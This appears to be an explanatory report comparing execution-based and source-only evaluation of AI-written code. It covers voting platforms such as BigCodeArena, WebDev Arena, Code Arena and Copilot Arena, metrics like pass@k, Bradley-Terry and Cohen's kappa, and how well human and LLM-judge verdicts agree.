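# Judging AI-written code by running it: does execution bring evaluation closer to human preferences?

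## What running a program adds to reading it

Execution-based evaluation judges a program by what happens when it runs, such as a test result, an error log, a rendered web page or a working application. In source-only judgement, a person or an automatic judge evaluates the code by reading it, without running it or seeing its output. The choice between them now matters in practice because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write a growing share of everyday software, and their code often reads well but fails when it runs. Researchers who compare these models need to judge each program, and for many requests the judgement that matters is that of the person who asked for the program.

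*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting platform where people run two models' code before choosing between them. One example is a request for a responsive photo gallery, a web page that rearranges its pictures to fit the screen. Both programs look reasonable as source code, so a user who only reads them has little to go on. When they are run, one displays a working grid of high-resolution pictures and the other falls short. Zhuo and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate their case for execution, so it shows that reading can mislead, but not how often.

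### Source text, test results and behaviour

Anyone judging the gallery can use its source code, its unit test results, or its observed behaviour. A unit test is a small program that checks whether code gives the expected result on a chosen input. For the gallery, a test might check that the page contains twelve images and that each thumbnail links to the right file. Both programs could pass even if one of them piles the pictures on top of each other. Observed behaviour is what a person notices when they open and use the page. An automatic judge usually has to rely on execution output, which is the printed text, error messages, plots and screenshots that a run produces.

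| Quality | Source text | Unit-test results | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | A careful reader may spot the fault, though a missing package is easy to overlook | Visible on the inputs that the tests use | Visible on the paths that the viewer tries |
| Layout | The reader has to imagine the page | A test can count elements but hardly rate their look | Visible at once |
| Feel of use | Mostly hidden | Mostly hidden | Visible to someone who clicks and types; a screenshot hides it |
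| Maintainability | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
| Security | Sometimes visible to an expert | Visible only where a test mounts an attack | Usually hidden, since a vulnerable page looks normal |

Running a program does not replace reading it, as the row on maintainability illustrates. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that code for a project that will grow has to be easy to understand, modify and reuse as well as correct. A user who sees only the finished gallery cannot tell how easy the code is to work with.

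Security is harder still, because a program can do everything its user asked and still contain a flaw. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six coding agents 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, with specifications that never mentioned security. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the programs passed the functional tests, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both functional and secure on only 25.1% of the tasks. In one example, a document importer handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially crafted one write files outside its directory, a flaw that nobody trying it with ordinary files would notice. An earlier benchmark, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), likewise found exploitable vulnerabilities in over 70% of the functionally correct code that agents wrote.

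Running a program can expose such flaws if someone attacks it during the run. The security experts who worked with Wu and colleagues found that many tests in their source collection inspected the program's text, so a solution could sometimes pass a security test by including the right comments. They rewrote the tests to attack the running program and check what it did.

*A comparison of software verification techniques* reports a controlled experiment at NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory in which code reading detected the most errors at the lowest cost, ahead of functional testing and structural testing (which exercises a program's internal paths). The experiment predates language models, and its readers were looking for faults, not choosing which page they would rather use. Still, it contradicts any general claim that running code is a better way to evaluate it than reading it.

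People who can run code don't always test it well. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, asked 17 people to assess AI-written Python functions. Eight used an editor that continuously displayed the values each line produced; the other nine had to click a Run button and read the output in a separate panel. All six failures to assess the code properly occurred in the group with the Run button. Three people in that group accepted a function that broke ties wrongly. One never ran it, and two tried only one suggestion, and only on the input provided. One of those two had relied on an incorrect comment that the function resolved ties alphabetically. The group was tiny and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.206 on each of the two tasks), so the experiment is more useful as a description of how people go wrong than as proof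 that displaying runtime values helps.

Running unknown code is risky too, so evaluators use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the code's time, memory and access. The sandbox in *MuninAI* (2026), a framework for research groups that host their own AI agents, has no network connection, a read-only file system with one scratch directory, and caps on memory, processes and running time. Such limits can affect the verdict. For example, a gallery that fetches its pictures from the web would show empty frames in this sandbox even if its code were correct. *MuninAI* also warns that a run without errors does not establish that the result is correct, which applies to every method in this field.

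### How unit tests became the standard measure

Until about 2021, researchers mostly graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, often with BLEU, a score that counts shared word sequences. But resemblance doesn't reliably show whether code is correct, because two programs can do the same thing with hardly a line in common. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed testing the code instead. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, and a solution counts as correct only if it passes every test. They wrote the problems by hand because models train on public code, which already contains solutions to many existing exercises. On these problems, the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped heavily.

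HumanEval also made a particular statistic popular. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so Chen and colleagues generated $n$ solutions per problem, counted the $c$ that passed, and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ solutions would pass:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ solutions that contain only failures. The benchmark score is the average of pass@$k$ over the problems. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to one problem and three pass. For $k = 1$ the formula gives $1 - 7/10 = 0.30$, the plain pass rate. For $k = 5$ there are 252 ways to choose five solutions, of which 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is $1 - 21/252 \approx 0.917$. The simpler estimate $1 - (1 - 0.3)^5$ gives 0.832, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

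The model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. Achieving the higher figure in practice requires a way to pick out the working solution, which a user who receives a single answer does not have. Pass@1, the one-attempt score, is therefore closer to ordinary use and remains a primary metric in current work such as *CodeForge-MA* (2026).

Passing shows only that the code works on the tests someone wrote. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how much this matters with a tool called EvalPlus. It uses ChatGPT to generate about 30 difficult inputs per problem, alters them automatically to produce roughly a thousand more, and compares each candidate's output with that of a reference solution. The expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, has 80 times as many tests as the original, and GPT-4's pass rate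 fell from 88.4% to 76.2% on it. The added tests also changed the rankings. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but outscored it on HumanEval+.

One function that passed the original tests was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted the list to a set, which doesn't preserve order, but the output happened to be correct for the original inputs. A reduced suite of about 16 well-chosen tests per problem lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%, nearly as much as the full suite did, so the number of tests was not the only thing that mattered. Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999.

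Tests can also reject correct code. SWE-bench Verified is a curated version of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems reported in software projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* acknowledged that the original benchmark's tests were often too specific, or unrelated to the reported problem, and so could reject correct solutions. The curated version still has such tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject working code. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any flawed tests among the unaudited problems.

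### From votes to rankings

For the gallery, it is more direct to ask people. A pairwise preference is a person's choice between two programs written for the same request, sometimes with a tie allowed. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the public website that set the pattern for collecting such choices in bulk. A visitor enters a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes keeps a model's reputation from influencing the choice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the site had collected over 3 million votes since its launch in May 2023.

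Votes become a ranking through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per competitor. If models $i$ and $j$ have strengths $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$, the probability that $i$ wins is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Only differences between strengths matter. Leaderboards usually rescale the strengths to match the Elo ratings used in chess, where a lead of $d$ points gives a winning probability of $1/(1 + 10^{-d/400})$. A model with a 100-point lead therefore wins $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25}) \approx 64\%$ of the votes.

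Like others before them, Zhuo and colleagues count both a tie and a "both bad" vote as half a win for each side, so two broken galleries affect the single ranking score in the same way as two excellent ones.

### LLM judges and reward models

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so much evaluation now relies on an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between comparing two answers, scoring one answer alone, and scoring with a reference answer. Many of the software engineering judges listed in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) score one program at a time, most often for correctness.

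Zheng and colleagues also found that the order of the answers and padding can sway such judges. When they had several models compare pairs of similar answers and then swapped the order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Padding a list with reworded copies of its own items fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 91.3% of the time and GPT-4 8.7% of the time. These models are old and the exact rates don't apply to current ones, but swapping the order is still an easy way to check any judge.

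Their result on mathematics bears more directly on code. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on some questions it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was shown had misled it. When the researchers had it solve each problem first and then gave it that solution as a reference, the failures dropped to 3 of 20. A judge that sees only source code faces a similar problem, since it has to work out what a program would do while looking at code that seems plausible. Execution output might serve as the missing reference, but this is a conjecture by analogy, and screenshots can mislead a judge in other ways.

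A reward model scores outputs as a stand-in for human preference, often to supply the signal for training another model. Many reward models learn from pairwise preferences using the same Bradley-Terry formula as leaderboards. Training adjusts the scores until the answer people chose tends to score higher than the one they rejected. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) stresses that each competitor on a leaderboard is a whole language model that has played many matches, whereas in reward modelling it is a single answer to a single request, and the reward model must predict scores for answers that nobody has compared. The term "reward model" is also sometimes applied to LLM judges, as in the evaluation on code by Zhuo and colleagues, where the "reward models" are general language models acting as judges.

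### Agreement, chance and ties

The usual way to assess an automatic judge is its agreement rate with people, the share of cases in which both give the same verdict. When the human vote serves as the correct answer, papers often call the same figure accuracy. Cohen's kappa corrects it for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ the rate to expect if each side kept its overall habits (how often it picks A, B or a tie) but chose at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person and an LLM judge each compare the same 100 pairs of programs:

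| | Person: A | Person: B | Person: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: A | 30 | 6 | 9 | 45 |
| Judge: B | 6 | 30 | 9 | 45 |
| Judge: tie | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 38 | 38 | 24 | 100 |

The judge and the person agree on 30 + 30 + 6 = 66 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.45 × 0.38 for A, the same for B, and 0.10 × 0.24 for ties, which adds up to 0.366. Kappa is therefore (0.66 − 0.366) / (1 − 0.366) ≈ 0.46. Dropping every pair that either of them called a tie leaves 72, and they agree on 60 of those, or 83%. Chance agreement rises to 50% and kappa to 0.67, even though neither the judge nor the person has changed.

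Real data show a similar pattern. With ties included, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 66% of the time and that the experts agreed with one another 63% of the time, against 33% for random verdicts. Without ties, the figures were 85%, 81% and 50%. Ties are hard to agree on, partly because people and models use them at different rates. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), the judge GPT-4.1 returned a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn requests, counting cases where both answers were poor. A judge that returns so few ties will almost always disagree with a person who votes for one.

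An accuracy figure therefore means little without knowing how many verdicts were possible. If all verdicts are equally common, 60% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of 0.40 with three options and 0.20 with two. Agreement among people matters just as much. A judge that matches human votes 66% of the time looks weak against a target of 100%, but respectable if experts match each other 63% of the time.

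People do not always prefer the program that passes more tests, so agreement with tests is different from agreement with people. The remaining questions are whether running the code changes people's verdicts or makes them more consistent from one person to the next, and whether it brings automatic judges' verdicts closer to people's.

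## Voting platforms where people run the code first

BigCodeArena, which Zhuo and colleagues opened in February 2025, adds a sandbox for running code to Chatbot Arena's format, in which users vote between two anonymous models. Two other platforms that let people run the code, WebDev Arena and Code Arena, have gathered many more votes. But BigCodeArena's team published its software, its instructions to the models and its votes, so it is the easiest platform to use for studying how people reach these votes and what can go wrong in the process.

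### One vote, step by step

One visitor to BigCodeArena asked for an app to plan online events and collect replies to invitations. For every request, the platform draws two models at random. Each model $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the probability of drawing models $i$ and $j$ is

$$p(i,j) = \frac{w_i w_j}{\sum_{k<\ell} w_k w_\ell}$$

With ten models of equal weight, each of the 45 possible pairs comes up 2.2% of the time, and each model takes part in 20% of the comparisons. New models temporarily get a higher weight so that they can catch up on votes. A model with a weight of 3 would take part in 43% of the comparisons if the other nine each had a weight of 1.

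Both models receive the request together with a system prompt, a fixed set of instructions that the visitor does not write. The prompt requires an explanation followed by a complete program in a single file, and lists the frameworks the program may use. It forbids images from the web and data sources that need an access key.

The rules for command-line programs, which print text rather than opening a window, affect what voters see before they vote. These programs must finish without user input and should print the results of example test cases that the model chooses. A visitor who asks for a sorting function therefore sees it sort only the lists the model picked, unless they edit the code, which the platform allows.

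Once the models have replied, the software extracts the code from each answer and uses its language label to select one of eight environments:

- React and Vue, two frameworks for interactive web pages
- Core Web, for plain HTML pages with their styling and scripts
- Streamlit and Gradio, which turn Python programs into dashboards and demos
- PyGame, for games
- Mermaid, which draws diagrams from text
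- Interpreter, for ordinary programs in languages such as Python, C++ and Rust

The software then reads the program's import lines, installs any missing packages, and inserts the code into a ready-made project of the right kind. For React and Vue, it also compiles the project. Each program runs in a fresh sandbox from the company E2B, so one run cannot affect the next. Limits on time and memory stop any program that loops forever.

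Neither result appears until both models have finished writing and the sandbox has finished running both programs. Otherwise, the faster model's app would appear first, and the visitor might settle on it or lose patience with the other one for reasons unrelated to quality. The drawback is that votes don't reflect speed, which people who use coding assistants care about. A model that takes two minutes to write an excellent page isn't penalized for being slower than one that takes ten seconds.

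The visitor can now use both programs, and the platform records each click, keystroke, scroll and window resize. The person who wanted the event planner began by picking a date, entering a time and a video link, and typing a placeholder name to test the form. They then complained that the interface looked boring and asked for emojis, graphics and brighter colours, which made the comparison as much about appearance as function. When the new version arrived, they entered a more detailed event and checked that it appeared in the list of upcoming events.

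Finally, visitors to BigCodeArena vote, choosing from the same four options as on Chatbot Arena. They can also judge correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and interface design separately. They can read the source code and the model's explanation at any point, so their judgments can still depend partly on reading.

### When the sandbox decides the vote

When a sandbox makes correct code fail, the visitor sees only the failure and will probably vote accordingly.

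Correct programs can fail in the sandbox because a package is missing. Python's import names do not always match its package names. For example, programs import a popular image-processing library as "cv2", but it installs as "opencv-python". An installer that relies on import lines has to allow for this, or the program will stop at its first line. Time limits can also stop correct programs, because a scientific simulation that needs several minutes looks the same as an infinite loop once the sandbox has stopped it.

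The ban on web pictures can also distort votes on requests like the photo gallery. A model that follows the ban fills its grid with placeholders, while one that links to real photographs anyway may produce the more attractive page if the pictures load, or a page of broken links if they don't. The vote then depends on whether the sandbox loads outside pictures, which has little to do with how well either model can build a gallery.

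WebDev Arena gives some idea of how often AI-written apps break. Arena (formerly called LMArena), the company behind Chatbot Arena, launched it in December 2024 for web applications only, also with sandboxes from E2B. About 18% of its votes were "both bad". Arena attributes many of these to packages that failed to install, errors in how apps tracked their state, and compilation errors in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type annotations. Some failures are plainly the model's fault, such as importing a library that does not exist. Blame is harder to assign for compilation errors, because browsers run the code without the type annotations, and a program that fails the type check might still have worked.

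Arena also measured how its own formatting rules affected scores. WebDev Arena required models to return their code in a fixed data structure, with separate fields for the explanation, the packages, the file path and the program itself. If a model could not produce this structure, a second model converted its answer. When Arena let the same models write freely, their scores rose by between 13 and 89 points. On the usual Elo scale, an 89-point lead means winning about 63% of the votes, so the format alone could make a model lose fairly clearly to one it would otherwise match. These platforms therefore rank each model together with a particular set of instructions and a particular sandbox, and the same model might do better or worse with different ones.

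### Who voted, and how long they looked

Over five months, BigCodeArena collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 IP addresses, an average of at most about 28 per address. Visitors could use the models for free but were not paid. Because votes came in slowly, Zhuo and colleagues also recruited 15 volunteers, gave them guidelines, and required each of their conversations to include at least two exchanges with the models.

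Twelve of the 15 volunteers had programmed in Python for at least three years, but only four reported any experience with JavaScript or TypeScript, the main languages of the web pages that make up the platform's largest category. The volunteers also seem to have been co-authors of the paper, which lists exactly 15 co-authors as contributing to data annotation. The model names were hidden, which limits how much this could bias the ranking.

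For the ranking, the team dropped every conversation that had fewer than two turns or in which no code ran, which left 4,731 votes. Only 10.5% of the conversations had a single turn, which accounts for about 1,500 of the roughly 9,400 lost. Most of the others presumably lacked a run, a vote or a second model, as the platform also lets people talk to one model alone. The filter makes the remaining votes more relevant to execution, but it also favours people who continued after the first answer. The volunteers were required to continue, so their share of the filtered votes is probably larger than their share of the traffic.

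The interaction records are the best evidence of how hard people test. The platform recorded 6,030 sessions in which someone used a program's interface, and Zhuo and colleagues analysed the length of 5,557 of them. In 72.0%, the person spent 30 seconds or less with the program. Another 22.5% lasted between 30 seconds and two minutes, and only 5.5% lasted longer. The averages by environment, for all the recorded sessions and with the longest first, are as follows:

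| Environment | Seconds | Clicks | Keystrokes | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Web | 59.6 | 6.3 | 18.8 | 1,699 |
| Streamlit | 45.8 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 45 |
| React | 32.3 | 6.2 | 12.0 | 3,107 |
| PyGame | 32.0 | 5.4 | 21.4 | 964 |
| Vue | 29.9 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 201 |
| Gradio | 26.1 | 4.2 | 13.7 | 14 |

In most sessions, voters took only a quick look at the running code. In half a minute and six clicks, a voter can notice that a page is blank, that a button does nothing or that one layout is much better than the other, but will rarely find out that an app loses its data after a reload or miscounts when two events overlap. The votes should therefore be more trustworthy on appearance and obvious failures than on correctness in unusual cases.

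The records also leave out much of the activity on the platform. Nearly 6,000 conversations used the Interpreter environment, where programs mostly print text or draw plots and have no interface to click on. Readers therefore cannot tell from session lengths how carefully anyone examined the output. Streamlit accounts for 1,254 conversations but only 45 recorded sessions.

The ranking is now out of date. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini came first, closely followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o, o1 and two Gemini 2.0 models formed the middle group, and two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.3 70B came last. The order stayed much the same when Zhuo and colleagues restricted the votes to pairs with matching environments or matching languages, which suggests that the leaders did not rank highly because of an easier mix of tasks. However, the published confidence intervals may be too narrow. They come from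 resampling the conversations, and if a few hundred people produced most of them, the votes are less independent than that method assumes.

### WebDev Arena and Code Arena

On WebDev Arena, a visitor typed a request such as "Build a simple chess game", tried two apps side by side, and voted. Simon Willison remarked in *WebDev Arena* that the site was really a benchmark for React, TypeScript and Tailwind (a styling library), because its instructions steered every model towards those tools. Each app also had to fit into one file. Arena listed this as a limitation because real projects use many files.

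Arena's front page offered sample prompts, and so many visitors clicked on them that when Arena removed the repeats from its analysis, the number of votes fell from 103,096 to 61,473. Only a few neighbouring models changed places on the leaderboard, which is reassuring about the ranking. But about 40% of the votes gave little information about what people want built.

On WebDev Arena, 26% of votes were ties, compared with 35% on Chatbot Arena. Both figures include votes of "both bad", which made up 18% of WebDev Arena's votes, so people called two apps equally good only about 8% of the time. Arena concluded that web apps are easier to tell apart than chat answers. This fits the idea that running a program makes differences visible, but the two sites also receive very different requests. Chess games might be easier to compare than essays even for someone who could only read the code.

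Platforms where people run the code before voting can still rank models differently. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led WebDev Arena with an average win rate of 76%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was second. On BigCodeArena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked below o3-mini, which was not in WebDev Arena's top three. The two platforms had different tasks, instructions and voters, and any of these differences could explain the reversal.

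Arena replaced the site with Code Arena, whose launch InfoQ (2025) reported in November 2025. On Code Arena, models work as agents that plan, use tools to create and edit files, run commands, and revise their work before anyone votes. Arena asks voters to consider the app's design and whether it works, is clear and responsive, and matches the request. Arena started a new leaderboard without the old site's votes, explaining that the two sets of votes came from different environments and scoring systems.

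Code Arena shows apps on screen while the models are still building them, so voters can see which model is quicker. Arena stores each model's latency with the vote, and says it checks how interface changes affect voting and corrects for them before updating the leaderboard. Even so, voters can favor the quicker model, which BigCodeArena prevents by displaying both models' results at the same time.

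Code Arena shows the voting buttons only after the visitor has previewed both apps, according to a help page from Arena (2026), whereas BigCodeArena made running the code optional and filtered the votes afterwards. A compulsory preview guarantees that every voter has opened both apps, but not that they tested either.

The site's leaderboard grew from 66,698 votes on 31 models in mid-December 2025 (LMArena, *WebDev Leaderboard*, 2025) to 391,241 votes on 90 models by 19 June 2026 (Arena, 2026). In May 2026, Arena divided web development into seven categories, each with its own ranking, and in July it added databases, user accounts and connections to outside services (Arena, *Product Changelog*, 2026). Arena's announcement gives the example of a members-only shop where customers have to log in to buy. An app like that is harder to judge in a short session, since security flaws rarely show in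 ordinary use.

The categories came from an analysis of more than 250,000 prompts. The most common, at roughly 29%, is what Arena calls reference-based design, in which people ask for something modelled on a known product. One user asked for a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows, a start menu and a taskbar clock. Simulations make up about 15%. A prompt can belong to several categories. Over time, the share of company websites, dashboards and consumer apps has grown and the share of games has shrunk, so the ranking reflects a changing mix of prompts.

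Researchers who use such votes tend to clean them first. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) kept only Code Arena votes on React sites that had built successfully, whose code differed by at least 5%, and which the user had tried for one to ten minutes. They also removed ties, which left 6,858 pairs. The one-minute minimum is strict compared with typical use of BigCodeArena, where nearly three-quarters of sessions ended within 30 seconds, although the two teams may have measured time differently. This filtering also removes the cases where running the code is most obviously useful, those in which one program doesn't start.

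*WebCraftBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated web apps, sampled 200 sessions from an internal copy of Code Arena. Six annotators reviewed every vote and corrected those that looked irresponsible, and two more people then checked a fifth of the results. The benchmark's team evidently did not consider a vote reliable just because the voter had been able to run both apps.

### Copilot Arena, where developers vote without running anything

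*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects votes while programmers work. Its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code shows a developer two suggestions for continuing their code, each from a different model, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the upper suggestion and Shift+Tab the lower one, and the accepted suggestion gets the vote. A developer who likes neither keeps typing.

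Developers vote before running the code, so this platform is the closest of the four to source-only judgement. They took a median of seven seconds to decide. If they ran their project soon afterwards and found that the suggestion broke it, their vote had already counted. In other respects, they were better placed to judge than BigCodeArena's visitors because they knew the surrounding code, had a real purpose for it and would have to work with the result.

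In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions in that time, so well under 1% led to a vote. Chi and colleagues controlled for differences in speed much as the BigCodeArena team did, by holding both suggestions until the slower one was ready and showing them in random order. Developers were still less likely to choose either suggestion when the pair arrived late, so slow models and the models paired with them collected fewer votes. To reduce this loss, Chi's team drew fast pairs more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

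The instructions given to the models mattered here too, even without a sandbox. Most tasks involved filling gaps in existing code, which chat models did badly because they repeated surrounding lines or got the format wrong. Chi and colleagues let the models repeat some of the surrounding code and then removed the duplicates automatically. Without this fix, developers would have been voting largely on formatting mistakes. On a test set of such gaps, it improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B from 7.4% to 49%.

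| Platform | What people compare | Running before the vote | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeArena | Programs in ten languages | Optional, but the ranking excludes sessions without a run | 4,731 after filtering |
| WebDev Arena | Single-file web apps | Both apps appear side by side, ready to use | 103,096, or 61,473 without repeated prompts |
| Code Arena | Web apps that agents build in several steps | The visitor must preview both apps | 391,241 by 19 June 2026 |
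| Copilot Arena | Short additions to the developer's own code | None | 11,604 |

The last row is not a fair control group for the other three, because the tasks and models also differed. A developer who accepts a few lines inside a large project is doing a different job from a visitor who asks for a chess game. If the platforms rank models differently, running the code is only one of several possible reasons.

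### What the votes cannot show

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that running code exposes problems that reading misses. Their votes do not test this, because nobody judged the same pairs from the source code alone. A proper test would show each pair to two randomly chosen groups, let only one group run the programs, and compare the verdicts. WebDev Arena and Code Arena also lack a group that only reads the code. Their votes record what people prefer after seeing the programs run, but not what the same people preferred beforehand.

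Another difficulty is that visitors choose the tasks, and people who come to a site that displays running programs tend to request something visually interesting. On BigCodeArena, web design, games, creative coding and diagrams made up 63% of the requests. The results of such programs are the hardest to imagine from source code, so running them ought to help more than running, say, a function that parses dates. Much professional programming is also missing, such as repairing an old system with thousands of files, which would not fit the single-file rule. Any benefit of execution in these data may therefore be smaller in other kinds of work.

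An honest vote can still be hasty or a matter of taste, and there is no way to tell which from a single click. The BigCodeArena team asked two experts to judge a sample of the pairs again. Because the experts also ran the code, their verdicts can show whether votes cast after running it are repeatable, but not whether running it makes them repeatable.

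## How consistently people judge code they have run

The two experts who re-judged BigCodeArena's votes each had more than five years of programming experience in the relevant languages and frameworks. Zhuo and colleagues randomly selected 470 of the 4,731 sessions used for the ranking and gave the experts the conversations blind. For each session, the experts had to run every program, try it out carefully and state a preference within ten minutes. Visitors to the site had mostly spent half a minute or less using a program.

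One expert agreed with the original voter in 80.4% of the sessions and the other in 86.0%, and the two experts agreed with each other in 83.2%. Cohen's kappa was 0.61, 0.72 and 0.67, respectively. With 470 sessions, sampling error is three or four percentage points in either direction, so the original voters agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. This is reassuring about votes cast after a quick look.

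However, the original voters, unlike the experts, had written the requests and knew what they wanted. Some were also volunteers following the team's guidelines. The figures may therefore overstate how consistently casual visitors would judge the code.

### Ties in the BigCodeArena figures

How impressive 83% is depends on whether ties counted, and Zhuo and colleagues do not explain how they handled votes for a tie or "both bad" in this comparison. But they published both the agreement rates and the kappas, so anyone can solve the kappa formula for the chance agreement $p_e$:

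$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

| Comparison | Agreement $p_o$ | Kappa | Implied chance agreement $p_e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert and original voters | 0.804 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Second expert and original voters | 0.860 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| The two experts | 0.832 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Two judges who only ever answer A or B, each half the time, agree by chance in 50% of cases. Ties lower that figure. If both judges call a tie in a share $t$ of cases and split the rest evenly between A and B, chance agreement is

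$$p_e = \frac{(1-t)^2}{2} + t^2$$

With ties as common as on WebDev Arena ($t = 0.26$), chance agreement would be 0.34. For it to reach 0.49, ties would have to make up about 1% of the verdicts, or at most 2% allowing for rounding in the published figures. An extreme lean towards one side of the screen could also raise chance agreement that far. With 26% ties, the judges would need to pick one side 64% of the time and the other 10%.

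The match counts suggest that there were a few ties. Over 470 sessions, the three agreement rates between pairs of judges correspond to 378, 404 and 391 matches, or 1,173 in total. If all three judges had answered only A or B, each session would have produced either one match or three, and the total would be even, because 470 odd numbers always add up to an even number. Since 1,173 is odd, either a judge called a tie or the team left out some sessions before calculating the percentages.

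Ties had almost no influence on the result in either case, so the 83% isn't a suitable ceiling for an automatic judge that can answer A, B or tie. Nobody has shown that people agree that often when ties count.

If nearly all the verdicts were A or B, we can also use the three agreement rates to estimate how often each judge disagreed with the other two. All three pairs of judges match when everyone agrees, and only one pair matches otherwise, so the rates add up to $1 + 2x$, where $x$ is the share of sessions on which all three agreed. That share is about 75%. The original voter disagreed with both experts in about 8% of sessions, the first expert was the odd one out in about 11%, and the second expert in about 6%.

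Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the task being interactive. Often both programs ran but handled input, error messages or the order of steps differently, and the verdict depended on what the judge tried. Running the code could therefore create some disagreement as well as remove it, because people who use an app for a few minutes may see quite different parts of it, while people who read its source file all have the same text.

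### WebDev Arena votes with ties included

*WEBDEVJUDGE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement rates with and without ties. The researchers were building a benchmark for automatic judges of web pages and wanted to know whether they could rely on existing human votes as the correct answers.

The benchmark began with 10,501 public votes from WebDev Arena. Removing identical requests left 6,730. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, then filtered out requests that were unsafe, unclear or called for little interaction, which left 2,460. The researchers tried to load both pages of every remaining pair in a standard environment and discarded 747 pairs (30%) because a page failed or needed unusual packages. They sampled 700 of the remaining 1,713 pairs and removed 46 by hand, leaving 654 in the benchmark.

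This filtering makes the judges' task harder because it removes pairs in which one page is blank. Almost anyone who runs the code in such a pair will choose the other page. BigCodeArena kept sessions in which a program had failed, as long as some code had run.

Two experts used the running pages and judged 100 pairs without shared criteria. Li and colleagues then repeated the exercise on 50 pairs with a detailed checklist, or "rubric". The table also includes the BigCodeArena figures, in the column where they seem to belong based on the calculation above.

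| Whose verdicts | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeArena, two experts | Not published | 83.2% |
| BigCodeArena, experts and original voters | Not published | 80.4% and 86.0% |
| WebDevJudge, two experts without a rubric | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| WebDevJudge, experts and original voters without a rubric | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| WebDevJudge, annotators with hand-written rubrics | 92.0% | 95.5% |
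| WebDevJudge, annotators with generated rubrics | 90.0% | 95.1% |

The experts disagreed on 35 of the 100 pairs, but leaving out ties raises their agreement from 65.0% to 91.3%. Assuming that "without ties" excludes every pair that either expert called a tie, 91.3% must be 21 out of 23, 42 out of 46, or 63 out of 69. The experts therefore picked opposite winners on only two, four or six pairs. In the other 29 to 33 disagreements, one expert picked a winner and the other called a tie.

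People who had used the same two pages rarely disagreed about which was better, but they often disagreed about whether the difference was big enough to matter. This has fairly little effect on a leaderboard, since a tie counts as half a win for each side. It matters more in a test of automatic judges, where a judge is marked wrong if it calls a tie when the person picked a winner, or the reverse.

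The two WebDevJudge experts agreed with each other more than with the original voters, even when ties were excluded. In BigCodeArena, by contrast, the voters did about as well as the experts. The WebDevJudge experts co-wrote the paper and had similar technical backgrounds, so they may share tastes that the public does not. The filtering may also have removed many of the easy pairs on which the public and the experts would have agreed.

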